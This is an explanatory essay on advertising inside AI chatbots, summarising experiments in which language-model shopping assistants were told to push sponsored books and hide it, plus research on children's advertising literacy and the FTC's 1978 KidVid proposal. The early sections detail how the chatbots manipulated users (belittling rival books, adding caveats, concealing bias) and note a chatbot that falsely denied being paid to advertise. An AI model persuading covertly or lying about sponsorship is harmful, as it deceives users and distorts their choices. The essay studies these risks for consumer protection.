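Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, priced from about $3 to $10, and picked one to receive after the study. A fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. The software chose these at random, so on average they were no better or worse than the others. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, meaning they published their predictions and planned analysis in advance. They randomly assigned people to different versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search page that listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top. In the second, a chatbot showed five books in a row, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions. In the third, the chatbot was told to persuade users to choose sponsored books and never to disclose this.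 The fourth used the same persuasion but showed a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In the fifth, the chatbot was told to persuade so subtly that users wouldn't notice any bias. Each chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese models Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
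|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot that merely put the sponsored book first made no significant difference to how often people chose that book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that rate by 34 percentage points. The danger therefore depends mostly on what the company tells the model to do. ChatGPT's present ads, which are separate from the reply, are closer to the chatbot that only put the sponsored book first than to the one told to persuade.

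The five models didn't differ significantly, though with only about 80 people per model in each version, the study could have missed moderate differences. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate in the third version, at 68%. The same model had seldom recommended the sponsor in the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, where the instruction was gentler and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much. In this study, it had a direct order to sell something harmless. The system prompt also said that the shop was part of an experiment, which may have made the models more likely to comply.

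### How the models sold the books

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' sales techniques into eleven types and had three newer models label every book description, counting a technique only when all three agreed. In the third version of the shop, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language far more often for sponsored books than for other books, a difference of 96 percentage points. They also linked sponsored books to the user's stated tastes more often (65 points) and wrote roughly 67 more words about each one. They rarely made claims that the catalogue contradicted (3 points).

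The chatbots also made books without a sponsor sound less appealing. These books were more likely to come with caveats or warnings (55 points) or to get a flat description that gave no reason to read them (42 points). For example, a chatbot might tell a user who wants a tense thriller that the sponsored one is exactly what she described and that another is well written but slow in places, and both statements could be true.

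Caveats and flat descriptions of the other books best predicted that people would choose a sponsored book, ahead of personal appeals. Lavish praise didn't predict their choices, perhaps because almost every sponsored book got it. These are only correlations, because the researchers didn't control which techniques a chatbot used in a given conversation. But they suggest that checking a shopping assistant only for false claims about the sponsor's product would miss most of the persuasion, and that checks also need to cover how it describes the alternatives.

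The chatbots that had to conceal their persuasion mostly stopped giving rival books flat descriptions and made half as many personal appeals, but they kept many of the caveats. This made them much less effective. Their rate was 14 points higher than the neutral chatbot's, compared with 34 points higher for the chatbots that didn't have to conceal their persuasion.

### Whether the buyers were worse off

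After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had merely given in to a sales pitch should have been more likely to take the money. Participants' confidence that their book suited them was also about the same in every version.

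The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, by 3 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1 point on the search page. Only about 38% had kept their book in the first place, so a 5-point drop is a net loss of roughly one in seven of those people. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels and the warning, so they apparently learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels.

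The swap also shows that participants had little at stake. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people gave theirs up for a dollar. (They believed they would get the book, but the researchers later found that they couldn't send e-books and paid participants the book's price in cash.) All five books in each row were also among the closest matches to the user's request, so someone who took the sponsored one probably lost little. By contrast, a customer who takes the sponsored flight to Mumbai loses about $800. The experiment can't show how many people would accept a chatbot's recommendation if the product cost more or suited them worse.

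### What people noticed

To calculate the detection score, the researchers first asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes marked the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that really were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. In the third version, 22% of participants reported bias and 80% of the books they marked were sponsored, so the average score was about 18%. The scores are low mainly because most people noticed nothing, while those who did usually identified the right books.

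The score for the labelled version probably understates what people knew. A participant who saw the labels but thought the advice was fair would have reported no bias and scored zero.

About 11% of people reported bias even when the chatbot was neutral, compared with about 15% for the concealed persuader, a difference small enough to be chance. In the earlier break-even example, each user who notices a tilted answer costs the company $2 on average. Suppose a sponsor also pays $1 for each sale and every choice becomes a sale. The concealed persuader produces 14 extra sponsored sales per 100 conversations, which earns the company 14 cents per conversation. If 4 more users in 100 notice, the company loses 8 cents per conversation, leaving a gain of 6 cents. The $1 and the $2 are invented, but the example shows that the risk of users noticing may not be enough to deter a company.

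Promotion can be harder to spot when the user isn't shopping. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. For two-thirds of them, the chatbot worked products into its replies. Half of this group also saw a "Sponsored" link in the bottom corner of each reply that contained an ad. About half of those shown the link said they hadn't noticed it, and only a handful clicked it.

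At least two-thirds of the people who received ads noticed products or brands, but many mistook them for ordinary suggestions. One participant thought the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references. With GPT-4o, the better of the two models, people rated replies with unlabelled ads as more helpful and credible than replies without ads. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference is uncertain, but the study found no sign that unlabelled ads made the chatbot seem worse.

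Opinions changed once the researchers brought up advertising. Many participants called ads in replies manipulative or intrusive. One found that the chatbot had written a plug for the design tool Canva into a cover letter. Another had asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it had said no. About 18 people questioned the chatbot about the ads or told it to remove them, far more than clicked the link. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting users control advertising through the conversation. This would work only if the chatbot answered questions about its ads truthfully.

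### Why adults miss advertising, and whether labels help

News websites had a similar problem with native ads that looked like ordinary articles. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, 242 people read a page containing a paid article with one of several labels, and only 17 (7%) identified it as advertising. In the second experiment, 17% did.

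Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition*, tested a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most of them read an article about mobile banking that was labelled as paid content, and some of the labels named Bank of America as the sponsor. Fewer than one in ten recognised the article as advertising.

These adults presumably knew what advertising was, but they didn't realise they were looking at it. The case for protecting adults therefore has to rest on how hard the advertising is to spot.

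Better labels make people more likely to recognise a paid article. In the first of Wojdynski and Evans's experiments, readers were seven times as likely to recognise one when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it said something like "brand voice" or "presented by". In the second, which tracked readers' eyes, 40% looked at a label at the top of the page and 90% looked at one in the middle. In *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, Amazeen and Muddiman also raised recognition by preparing people for a persuasive tactic before they met it, a method called inoculation.

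Publishers have a reason not to make ad labels too clear. Amazeen and Wojdynski found that readers who recognised the paid article as advertising thought less of the publisher. The researchers also cite evidence that some publishers made labels less prominent after advertisers complained that readers could recognise the ads too easily. A company that puts ads in a chatbot's replies would face the same temptation.

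Seeing a label may not change what people choose. In the e-book experiment, the label and warning together nearly doubled the detection score but reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points. The true effect could be anywhere from a 15-point reduction, which would undo nearly half of the persuasion, to a 4-point increase. The comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the labelled version ran in a separate experiment two weeks later.

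The sponsorship labels barely changed the chatbots' sales pitch, and occasionally a chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. A user who reads the label still sees a long, warm description of one book and a few dull words about another, with no neutral description for comparison.

A label can be useful even to someone who buys the product anyway. The sponsored books were as good as the others, so a reader could see the label and still sensibly choose a sponsored book because it appealed to her. The drop after the debriefing suggests that at least some people had not made such an informed choice. The experiment didn't test whether people would ignore the label on a product that was clearly worse for them, which would be more worrying.

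### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An assistant could also influence people gradually, over months of ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for about four weeks before the experiment began.

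For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the chatbot that argued against their view of basic income whenever it fit naturally into the conversation. It could do this only once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive scale combining three questions showed a small effect of covert persuasion, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

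The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, it raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

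Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the covert mentions were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert mention in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was about three times the average. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades quickly.

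Participants who used the selling chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to say that their chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They didn't send detectably fewer messages, but the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether real customers would leave.

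### Why a purchase may be easier to influence

The concealed persuader in the bookshop added 14 points in one short session, while the political chatbot added about 1 point in eight weeks. The main reason is probably that every visitor to the bookshop had come to talk about books. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues supports this explanation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which covertly portrayed social media favourably to half of them. This moved attitudes about five times as far as the political chatbot's eight weeks on basic income did, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

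Someone who asks an assistant which tent to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation, so the advertiser also doesn't have to wait for a chance to mention its product. An assistant that brought up tents during conversations about tax would probably do as badly as the political chatbot.

People may also have less reason to resist a sales pitch than a political argument. The political chatbot always argued against the user's existing opinion, if she had one. Few people have a settled preference between two thrillers they have never heard of, and someone who takes the chatbot's suggestion doesn't have to admit she was wrong.

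A chatbot can also make a sale even if its persuasive effect lasts only a few minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. After a typed conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Some four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, but the charity already had the money from the first one.

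In the political experiments in the same paper, the AI's effect on attitudes shrank from 13 points to 2 over five to ten months. That would be a serious problem for a campaign that started long before an election, but it would matter much less to a shop unless customers began returning their purchases.

The AI's advantage over people seems to come largely from the amount of information it supplies. In the political conversations it wrote 294 words per reply, while champion debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. If shopping works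 the same way, customers can't be relied on to notice when a chatbot gets the facts wrong in a sponsor's favour.

These results may not carry over to expensive purchases. Nobody in the book or donation experiments spent money they had brought with them, and someone buying a laptop or insurance can check reviews, ask a friend or wait a week. But they may also rely more on an adviser because the product is hard to judge. The evidence applies more directly to small purchases, which together can bring in a lot of revenue.

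The book experiment also covered only one session. A customer who gets a bad tent may distrust the assistant's next recommendation, or she may blame the manufacturer and keep asking the assistant what to buy.

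## How children learn to recognise persuasion, and whether recognition protects them

The adults who mistook a paid article for news had presumably learned about advertising as children. Psychologists have studied the stages of this learning since the late 1960s. Laws that protect children from advertising often assume that children can resist an advertisement if they understand what it is for. Researchers know much more about when children gain this understanding than about whether it protects them.

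### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. In their model, someone facing a sales pitch draws on three kinds of knowledge: about the topic, about the persuader, and about persuasion itself. A woman in a phone shop may know a lot about batteries and be aware that the salesman earns commission. When he mentions that he owns the phone she is looking at, she also needs to know that salespeople say such things to win trust.

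Suppose she then overhears him telling the next customer that he owns a different phone. His remark to her, which had seemed like friendly information, now looks like a technique. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. She may reconsider everything else he told her and trust it less. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, note that people can feel deceived when something they took as genuine turns out to be meant to persuade. That would explain why many users of the advertising chatbot built by Tang and colleagues called its replies manipulative only after the researchers brought up advertising.

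Recognising a tactic doesn't always make people resist it. If a shop offers free returns for 30 days, a customer may know the offer is meant to win her over and still trust the shop more, because a dishonest shop would lose a lot of money on it. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which thinking about persuasion could make people find a seller more credible. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of many studies, finds that persuasion knowledge usually makes people think less of what marketers do, but the results vary considerably.

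### What children understand at different ages

To recognise persuasion, children must first be able to tell an advertisement from the content around it. Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004) reviewed the research for the American Psychological Association in *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*. They found that most children under 4 or 5 describe a commercial as if it were another scene in the programme. Slightly older children notice a difference, but mainly that commercials are shorter or funnier.

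Announcements such as "We'll be right back after these messages" generally don't help young children tell adverts from programmes, probably because the announcements look like the rest of the programme and often feature its characters. Young children find it even harder to tell the two apart when a programme's own character advertises a product, as when Fred Flintstone promotes a breakfast cereal during *The Flintstones*.

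A child who can pick out the commercials may still not know what they are for. Selling intent is the aim of getting someone to buy a product, and persuasive intent is the aim of changing what someone thinks or wants. Persuasive intent is harder to grasp, because the child has to realise that someone is trying to change her mind. Wilcox and colleagues cite an experiment in which 6-year-olds couldn't describe themselves favourably to improve their chances of being picked for a team. A child who can't yet do this will have trouble noticing when a toy company does it. Another researcher used *Sesame Street* characters to show that preschool children understand buying much earlier than selling.

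*Development and persuasion understanding* tested how well primary-school children understood other people's thoughts and beliefs, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Children who were better at this also had a better grasp of selling intent, even after the researchers accounted for age and language skills. They understood selling intent better than persuasive intent.

Wilcox and colleagues conclude that most children don't recognise persuasive intent before the age of 7 or 8. Even 8-year-olds, they add, tend to know only that a commercial is meant to sell something, not that it is biased. By the stricter definition, these children mostly understand selling intent rather than persuasive intent. In *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg report from their own earlier research that understanding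 of selling intent grows from the age of 8, while understanding of persuasive intent rises noticeably only at about 10.

Children seem to know even less when they have to explain advertising in their own words. *Children and commercial communications* (2014), a literature review on the website of Britain's Advertising Association, describes a study in which no 6-year-olds talked about advertising as persuasion, while one in four 8-year-olds and one in three 10-year-olds did.

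| What the child can do | Approximate age |
|---|---|
| Tell television commercials from programmes | 4–5 |
| Understand that a commercial wants people to buy something | From about 8 |
| Understand that it wants to change what people like or believe | Rises at about 10, still below adult level at 12 |
| Use this knowledge without a reminder | Perhaps not fully before 12 |

A Dutch survey compared children aged 8 to 12 with 198 adults aged 18 to 30. Its English version, *Comparing children's and adults' cognitive advertising competences in the Netherlands* (2010), concludes that most children recognise advertisements as well as adults do by about age 9 or 10. The Dutch version, *Reclamewijsheid in ontwikkeling*, puts the age at 10 or 11 and adds that 12-year-olds still don't understand advertising's purpose as well as adults do.

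Children also come to understand some tactics sooner than others. For *Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics*, researchers asked 34 advertisers what they hoped to achieve with six tactics, including celebrity endorsements and free gifts. They then asked 209 children aged 8 to 12 and 96 adults what those tactics were for. Understanding improved markedly at around age 10, and children generally understood celebrity endorsements earlier than the other tactics.

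Age is only a rough guide to how well a particular child understands advertising. A meta-analysis of 23 studies, which Wilcox and colleagues discuss, found a correlation of 0.37 between age and understanding of advertising's intent, so age accounted for about 14% of the variation. The meta-analysis mixed tests of selling intent with tests of persuasive intent, which may have made the result less clear.

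Wilcox and colleagues report that children who watch a lot of television, and so presumably see many more commercials, understand their purpose no better than other children of the same age. Young children apparently have to develop the necessary mental abilities before experience can teach them much about advertising.

### Why different tests give different ages

Researchers often measure children's understanding of advertising by asking them why television shows commercials. This method can underestimate what children know, because a child may know the answer but be unable to put it into words. Owen, Auty and colleagues (2007), in *Children's understanding of advertising*, suggest that differences in method may explain why studies disagree.

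In 1980, Donohue and colleagues showed children aged 3 to 6 a commercial and asked them to pick the picture of what it was meant to get them to do. One picture showed a mother and child buying cereal in a supermarket, and the other showed a child watching television. About 80% chose the supermarket, which the researchers took as evidence that the children understood persuasive intent.

With only two pictures, a child who guesses will be right half the time. If 60% of the children knew the answer and the other 40% guessed, 80% would choose correctly. Some may also have picked the supermarket because the picture had cereal in it. Wilcox and colleagues say that many attempts to repeat the result failed, and that even a child who chooses correctly may know only that the commercial is meant to sell something.

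Yes-or-no questions have a different weakness. Rozendaal and colleagues showed children three commercials and asked whether each one was meant to make them buy the product, and whether it was meant to make them like the product. The children said yes 82% of the time to the first question and 63% to the second. But "yes" was always the right answer, so a child who agreed with everything would get full marks. The lower score on the second question is still informative, because a child who agreed with everything would have scored equally well on both.

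### Whether children who understand advertising want less

Rozendaal and colleagues also used their 2007 survey of 296 children aged 8 to 12 at three Dutch schools to test whether understanding advertising protects children. To estimate how much advertising each child saw, they asked how often the child watched six programmes surrounded by a lot of commercials. They also asked how often commercials made the child want seven kinds of product, including toys, food and computer games. The children answered both sets of questions on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (very often).

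Children who saw more advertising wanted the products more. This link was no weaker among children who were better at recognising commercials or understanding that they want people to buy. Understanding persuasive intent did make a difference, but the direction depended on age. The published results imply this equation for a child with average scores on the other two abilities:

*strength of link = 0.28 + 0.06P − 0.06A − 0.10PA*

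The strength of the link is how many points desire rises with each extra point of exposure. *P* is the number of commercials that the child said were meant to make her like the product, minus the average of 1.88. *A* is her age minus the average of 10.07 years. For a 9-year-old who said this of all three commercials, *P* is 1.12 and *A* is −1.07, so the strength is about 0.53.

| Age | Said yes for one commercial | Said yes for all three |
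|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The link almost disappears among the 12-year-olds who understood persuasive intent best, but it is more than twice as strong among the 9-year-olds who understood it best as among the 9-year-olds who understood it least. Rozendaal and colleagues suggest that children who know more about advertising take in a commercial more easily, and that the younger ones can't yet use their knowledge to argue against it.

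Another possible explanation is that some young children tend to give the highest answer to every question. Such a child would say that she watches every programme very often, wants every product very often, and thinks every commercial is meant to make her like it. A few children like this would strengthen the link between viewing and wanting products among those who seemed to understand persuasive intent best.

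The apparent protection among older children is also uncertain. The researchers tested six ways in which understanding might change the link, and only one was statistically significant. If understanding made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about a quarter of the time. The survey can't show what caused the children's desires, because a generally sceptical 12-year-old might both see through commercials and want fewer toys.

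Other studies have had mixed results. Rozendaal and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Robertson and Rossiter in which children who understood what commercials were for wanted the advertised products less. But they also cite a 2007 study by Mallinckrodt and Mizerski of young children playing a video game built around a brand, which found no evidence that understanding reduced the game's influence. A 1984 study of celebrity endorsements found no such evidence either.

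Livingstone and Helsper (2006), in *Does advertising literacy mediate the effects of advertising on children?*, reviewed research on food advertising and what children choose to eat. Teenagers know more about advertising than young children do, so it should affect them less if understanding protected people. Livingstone and Helsper found no sign of this. They think advertising persuades people in different ways at different ages. A cartoon tiger might appeal to a 5-year-old, while a teenager might respond to a clever argument or the promise of looking cool.

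Understanding may still give some protection, despite their finding. Companies make different advertisements for teenagers than for small children, and presumably drop the ones that don't work. Teenagers might be far more easily persuaded if they knew as little as 5-year-olds. But a government can't assume that young people are safe from advertising once they understand it.

More recent research supports this caution. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of 6- to 17-year-olds published since 2010, mostly to test regulators' common assumption that adolescents can resist advertising for unhealthy products. A combined analysis of nine studies found that such advertising made young people of all ages like the brand or product more, and that greater understanding of advertising did not protect them.

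### Why people don't use what they know

People who know how advertising works still have to remember it when they encounter an ad. In a 1999 review of research on children as consumers, Deborah Roedder John argued that children may not be fully able to do this without prompting until about age 12. Rozendaal and colleagues add that following a commercial may take up all of a younger child's attention. The child may then not think about who paid for it.

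Emotions also matter because children often enjoy commercials as entertainment, and a fun commercial can make the product attractive without giving any reasons they could dispute. Rozendaal and colleagues point out that most adults, too, readily admit that an advertisement can tempt them even when they know it is an advertisement.

Product placement, where a company pays for its brand to appear in a film or programme, makes remembering even harder. Children in one set of interviews thought that M&M's appeared in a film about the Smurfs because both are blue. Nearly all of them understood the tactic once someone explained it, but some doubted that it worked because they thought nobody notices the sweets. The users of the advertising chatbot who thought it had mentioned Coursera because Coursera was popular made the same kind of mistake, as an innocent explanation came to mind first for them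 too.

*Implicit persuasion in interactive marketing*, a memo on marketing to children, argues that implicit persuasion undermines the search for a "magic age" at which advertising becomes fair. If an advertisement influences people without their noticing, knowing that advertisements are meant to persuade does little to protect them. The argument is strongest for hidden advertising, because an older child can at least be suspicious of an ordinary commercial.

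### Labels and lessons

A label can remind people of what they already know. A meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues found that disclosing sponsorship made people more likely to recognise advertising and resist it, and lowered their opinion of the brand. People who recognised that a company had paid for something remembered the brand better but didn't like it less. Their opinion changed only when they understood that the content was meant to persuade them. A label that people notice but don't understand could therefore help the advertiser.

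The wording of a disclosure strongly affects whether young children understand it. Wilcox and colleagues report that fewer than one in four children from kindergarten to second grade (roughly 5 to 8 years old) understood "some assembly required" in a toy commercial, while more than twice as many understood "you have to put it together." Young children would probably also understand "A company paid us to show you this" more easily than "Sponsored".

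Even children who have seen an advertising label may not become more critical. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children's Advertising Literacy* examined labels on vlogs, online videos in which presenters talk about their lives. The label had no detectable effect on children's critical attitudes towards advertising, measured with a sorting task and a questionnaire, or on what they thought of the brand. Children who gave more critical answers in the questionnaire liked the brand less, so a critical attitude may help protect them.

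In a different experiment, 8- to 12-year-olds watched influencers' videos, and those who correctly remembered the label were more likely to recognise the advertising and understand its purpose. Some of this difference would be expected even if the label had no effect, because attentive children are more likely both to remember a label and to understand the video's purpose.

Schools can also teach children about advertising. Stanley and Lawson, in *The effects of an advertising based intervention on critical thinking*, tested lessons for 50 third and fourth graders, who are usually 8 to 10 years old. Afterwards, the pupils knew more about advertising and were better at judging arguments and writing persuasive ones. Having children write their own sales pitch is a sensible way to teach persuasive intent, since they must consider what would change another person's mind. But these improvements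 don't show that the pupils would want fewer advertised toys.

Rozendaal and colleagues make the same objection to advertising education. Earlier trials had shown that lessons can increase children's knowledge of advertising, but the Rozendaal survey suggests that knowledge alone may not be enough to protect them. A better trial would offer pupils an advertised product weeks after the lesson, without mentioning advertising, and compare their choices with those of pupils who hadn't had the lesson.

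Parents may be more useful than lessons because they can comment while an advertisement is on. In the Dutch survey, children whose parents talked to them more about advertising wanted the advertised products slightly less, even after the researchers accounted for how much advertising the children saw. This too is only a correlation, but it suggests that a child alone with a screen could be worse off without a parent there to comment.

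### From television to chatbots

Wilcox and colleagues describe a game on Barbie.com, an early children's website, that asked a girl about her favourite clothes and activities. It then suggested which Barbie doll would be a good friend for her, based on their shared interests. The game had no commercial break, and the sales pitch looked like a result she had earned by answering the questions. An advertising-funded assistant that asks about a user's tastes before recommending a sponsor's headphones works in much the same way, which makes the game a closer parallel than a television commercial.

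Young children first tell commercials from programmes by noticing that commercials are shorter or funnier. A promotion within an AI assistant's answer would not differ from the surrounding text in these ways. A separate box below the answer, like the ones in ChatGPT, gives a child more clues that it is an advertisement. OpenAI's age limit for ads might not protect a child who borrows a parent's phone.

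Research on television can't show whether children think of a chatbot as a seller, a friend or a neutral source of facts. This could affect which protections work. A child who sees it as a seller may already be a little suspicious, while one who sees it as a friend may feel that doubting it would be unkind. A child who thinks of it as being like an encyclopedia may not suspect that anyone gains from its answers. In that case, a label would have to mark which words are the advertisement and explain that a company is paying for them.

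Researchers could test whether children recognise a chatbot's attempts to persuade them, and whether recognition protects them, by giving children of different ages two versions of a chatbot, one with paid recommendations and one without. They could ask who wants the child to have the recommended toy and who gets money if the child buys it, letting some children answer in words and others by choosing from several pictures. The version without paid recommendations would identify children who say a recommendation is advertising even when it isn't. Offering a real toy at the end would show whether the children who understood the advertising also resisted it.

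Adults start with an advantage because they can already imagine what a company wants them to think. According to *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a summary of the model, people also keep learning about persuasion throughout adulthood as marketers introduce new tactics. But they need a way to discover those tactics. The woman in the phone shop learned something because she overheard the salesman talking to the next customer, but people who use a chatbot alone don't see what it recommends to anyone else.

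## The case for restricting advertising to children, and the American rule abandoned in 1981

In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed banning all television advertising to children too young to understand it. The agency spent three years on the proposal, collected more than 66,000 pages of comments and testimony, and then dropped it. Supporters of the rule, known as KidVid, relied on research showing that young children don't recognise persuasion. They also had reasons that don't depend on what a child understands, some of which apply to adults.

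### The reasons and the replies

A commercial can deceive a young child without containing a false statement. In *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, Westen (2006), who ran the FTC's rulemaking, recalls how a psychologist explained this to the agency. To a very young child, the cartoon mascot Tony the Tiger was a friend who loved her and wanted her to eat Frosted Flakes so she would grow up big and strong. She didn't know that a cereal company wrote his lines. The FTC already treated some similar omissions as deceptive. It had stopped companies from using actors in white coats and stethoscopes to sell products, because viewers would assume that doctors recommended the products.

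A common objection to restricting advertising to children is that parents make the purchases and understand what commercials are. Westen answers that companies wouldn't spend $15 billion a year advertising to children if children had no influence. That spending is a good reason to think the advertising affects what families buy, but some parents may simply be glad to know what their child would like. Westen also argues that deceiving a child is wrong whether or not she has a parent to protect her. Some people argue that being fooled by advertising toughens children up, but children who watch a lot of television understand commercials no better than others their age.

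Advertising might also be unfair to children who aren't deceived. A 9-year-old may know that a commercial is selling sweets and still be unable to weigh the taste today against a filling in three years. Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, told a conference in 1977 that children have "a credulousness that comes from inexperience which advertisers exploit", according to *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit's ruling in a lawsuit over his remarks. Other areas of law make allowances for children's inexperience. Minors can get out of most contracts, and homeowners must fence their swimming pools because a small child may not see the danger.

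Critics replied that "unfair" could mean almost anything. Mnookin and Foote (1980) objected that the FTC had based its case mainly on unfairness, which had few legal precedents, rather than on deception, which had clearer limits. Most advertising appeals to some weakness, such as vanity or a sweet tooth, so a regulator needs a way to decide which weaknesses advertisers may not appeal to.

Another argument was that advertising led children to pressure their parents. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Children + TV Ads*, an American news broadcast of the period, described children dictating what their families ate "by browbeating and other methods". Pertschuk (1981), in *Stoning the National Nanny*, a lecture on the affair, asked whether companies should be free to turn children of 3 to 5 into "programmed pleaders for advertised products". Companies gain sales from this pleading, while leaving parents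 to deal with the tantrums when they refuse.

The obvious reply is that saying no is part of a parent's job. Beales, who then headed the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, adds in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (2004) that it had become easier to keep commercials away from children. The share of American households with a video recorder rose from 1% in 1980 to 91.5% in 2003. But children whose parents use a recorder to avoid commercials can still hear about the cereal at school.

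The health argument was mostly about teeth. Westen says that children saw 7,000 commercials a year for sugary products, and that the average 18-year-old had fourteen decayed teeth. But the FTC's staff found little evidence that television advertising made children eat more sugar. Beales points out that the share of children aged 6 to 17 with no cavities in their permanent teeth rose from 26% to 55% over the next two decades, thanks partly to fluoride and better dental care. A ban therefore wasn't necessary for better teeth, though the commercials could still have done harm. Later experiments did find some effect on eating, including the one in which children ate more crisps after seeing Gary Lineker's commercial.

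Another objection to a restriction, whatever the reason for it, is that advertising pays for children's programmes, so a ban would punish the broadcasters who served young children best. Westen suggests other ways to pay for the programmes, such as tax credits, more money for public television, or requiring broadcasters to show children's programmes in return for their free use of the airwaves, but the FTC couldn't order any of these itself.

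The other reply is free speech. In 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment gives advertising some protection. In 1980 it set out a test for restrictions on truthful advertising of legal products. The government must have a substantial interest, the restriction must directly advance it, and a more limited restriction must not serve equally well. Westen's answer is that the First Amendment doesn't protect deception. But a commercial that deceives a 4-year-old may be perfectly honest to her father on the same sofa. In 2001 the court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools, partly because it kept lawful information from adults. (Canada's Supreme Court had by then upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children.)

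### How KidVid failed

Consumers Union, Action for Children's Television and the Center for Science in the Public Interest petitioned the FTC to act. According to UCSF's *FTC Children's Advertising*, an archive of the hearings, the petitions sought a ban on advertising sugary snacks during programmes that were directed at children or whose audience was at least half children. The head of the Food and Drug Administration also urged the FTC to act. The FTC's staff went further than the petitions, and in April 1978 the agency published three main proposals.

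| Proposal | Children it was meant to protect | Why the staff gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all television advertising | Under 8 | They mostly watched the same programmes as older people |
| Ban television advertising for the foods worst for teeth | 8 to 11 | Scientists had no agreed way to rank foods |
| Make advertisers of other sugary foods pay for health messages | 8 to 11 | The staff couldn't show that the advertising had distorted children's ideas about nutrition |

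The middle proposal was harder to put into practice than it sounds, because sugar content turned out to be a poor guide to tooth decay. Decay also depends on how often people eat a food and how long it sticks to their teeth. A ban based on the risk of decay might have covered raisins and allowed fizzy drinks. Westen recalls that potato crisps were among the worst foods, and that a Swedish study apparently linking chocolate with less decay complicated his staff's attempt to define sweets by their chocolate content.

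By then the FTC was also losing the political argument. On 1 March 1978, before the agency had formally proposed anything, a *Washington Post* editorial said the plan would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". Pertschuk had expected politicians to hesitate before siding with junk-food advertisers against children. He says in his lecture that the editorial took away his best defence by presenting the FTC, rather than the advertisers, as the threat to parents' authority.

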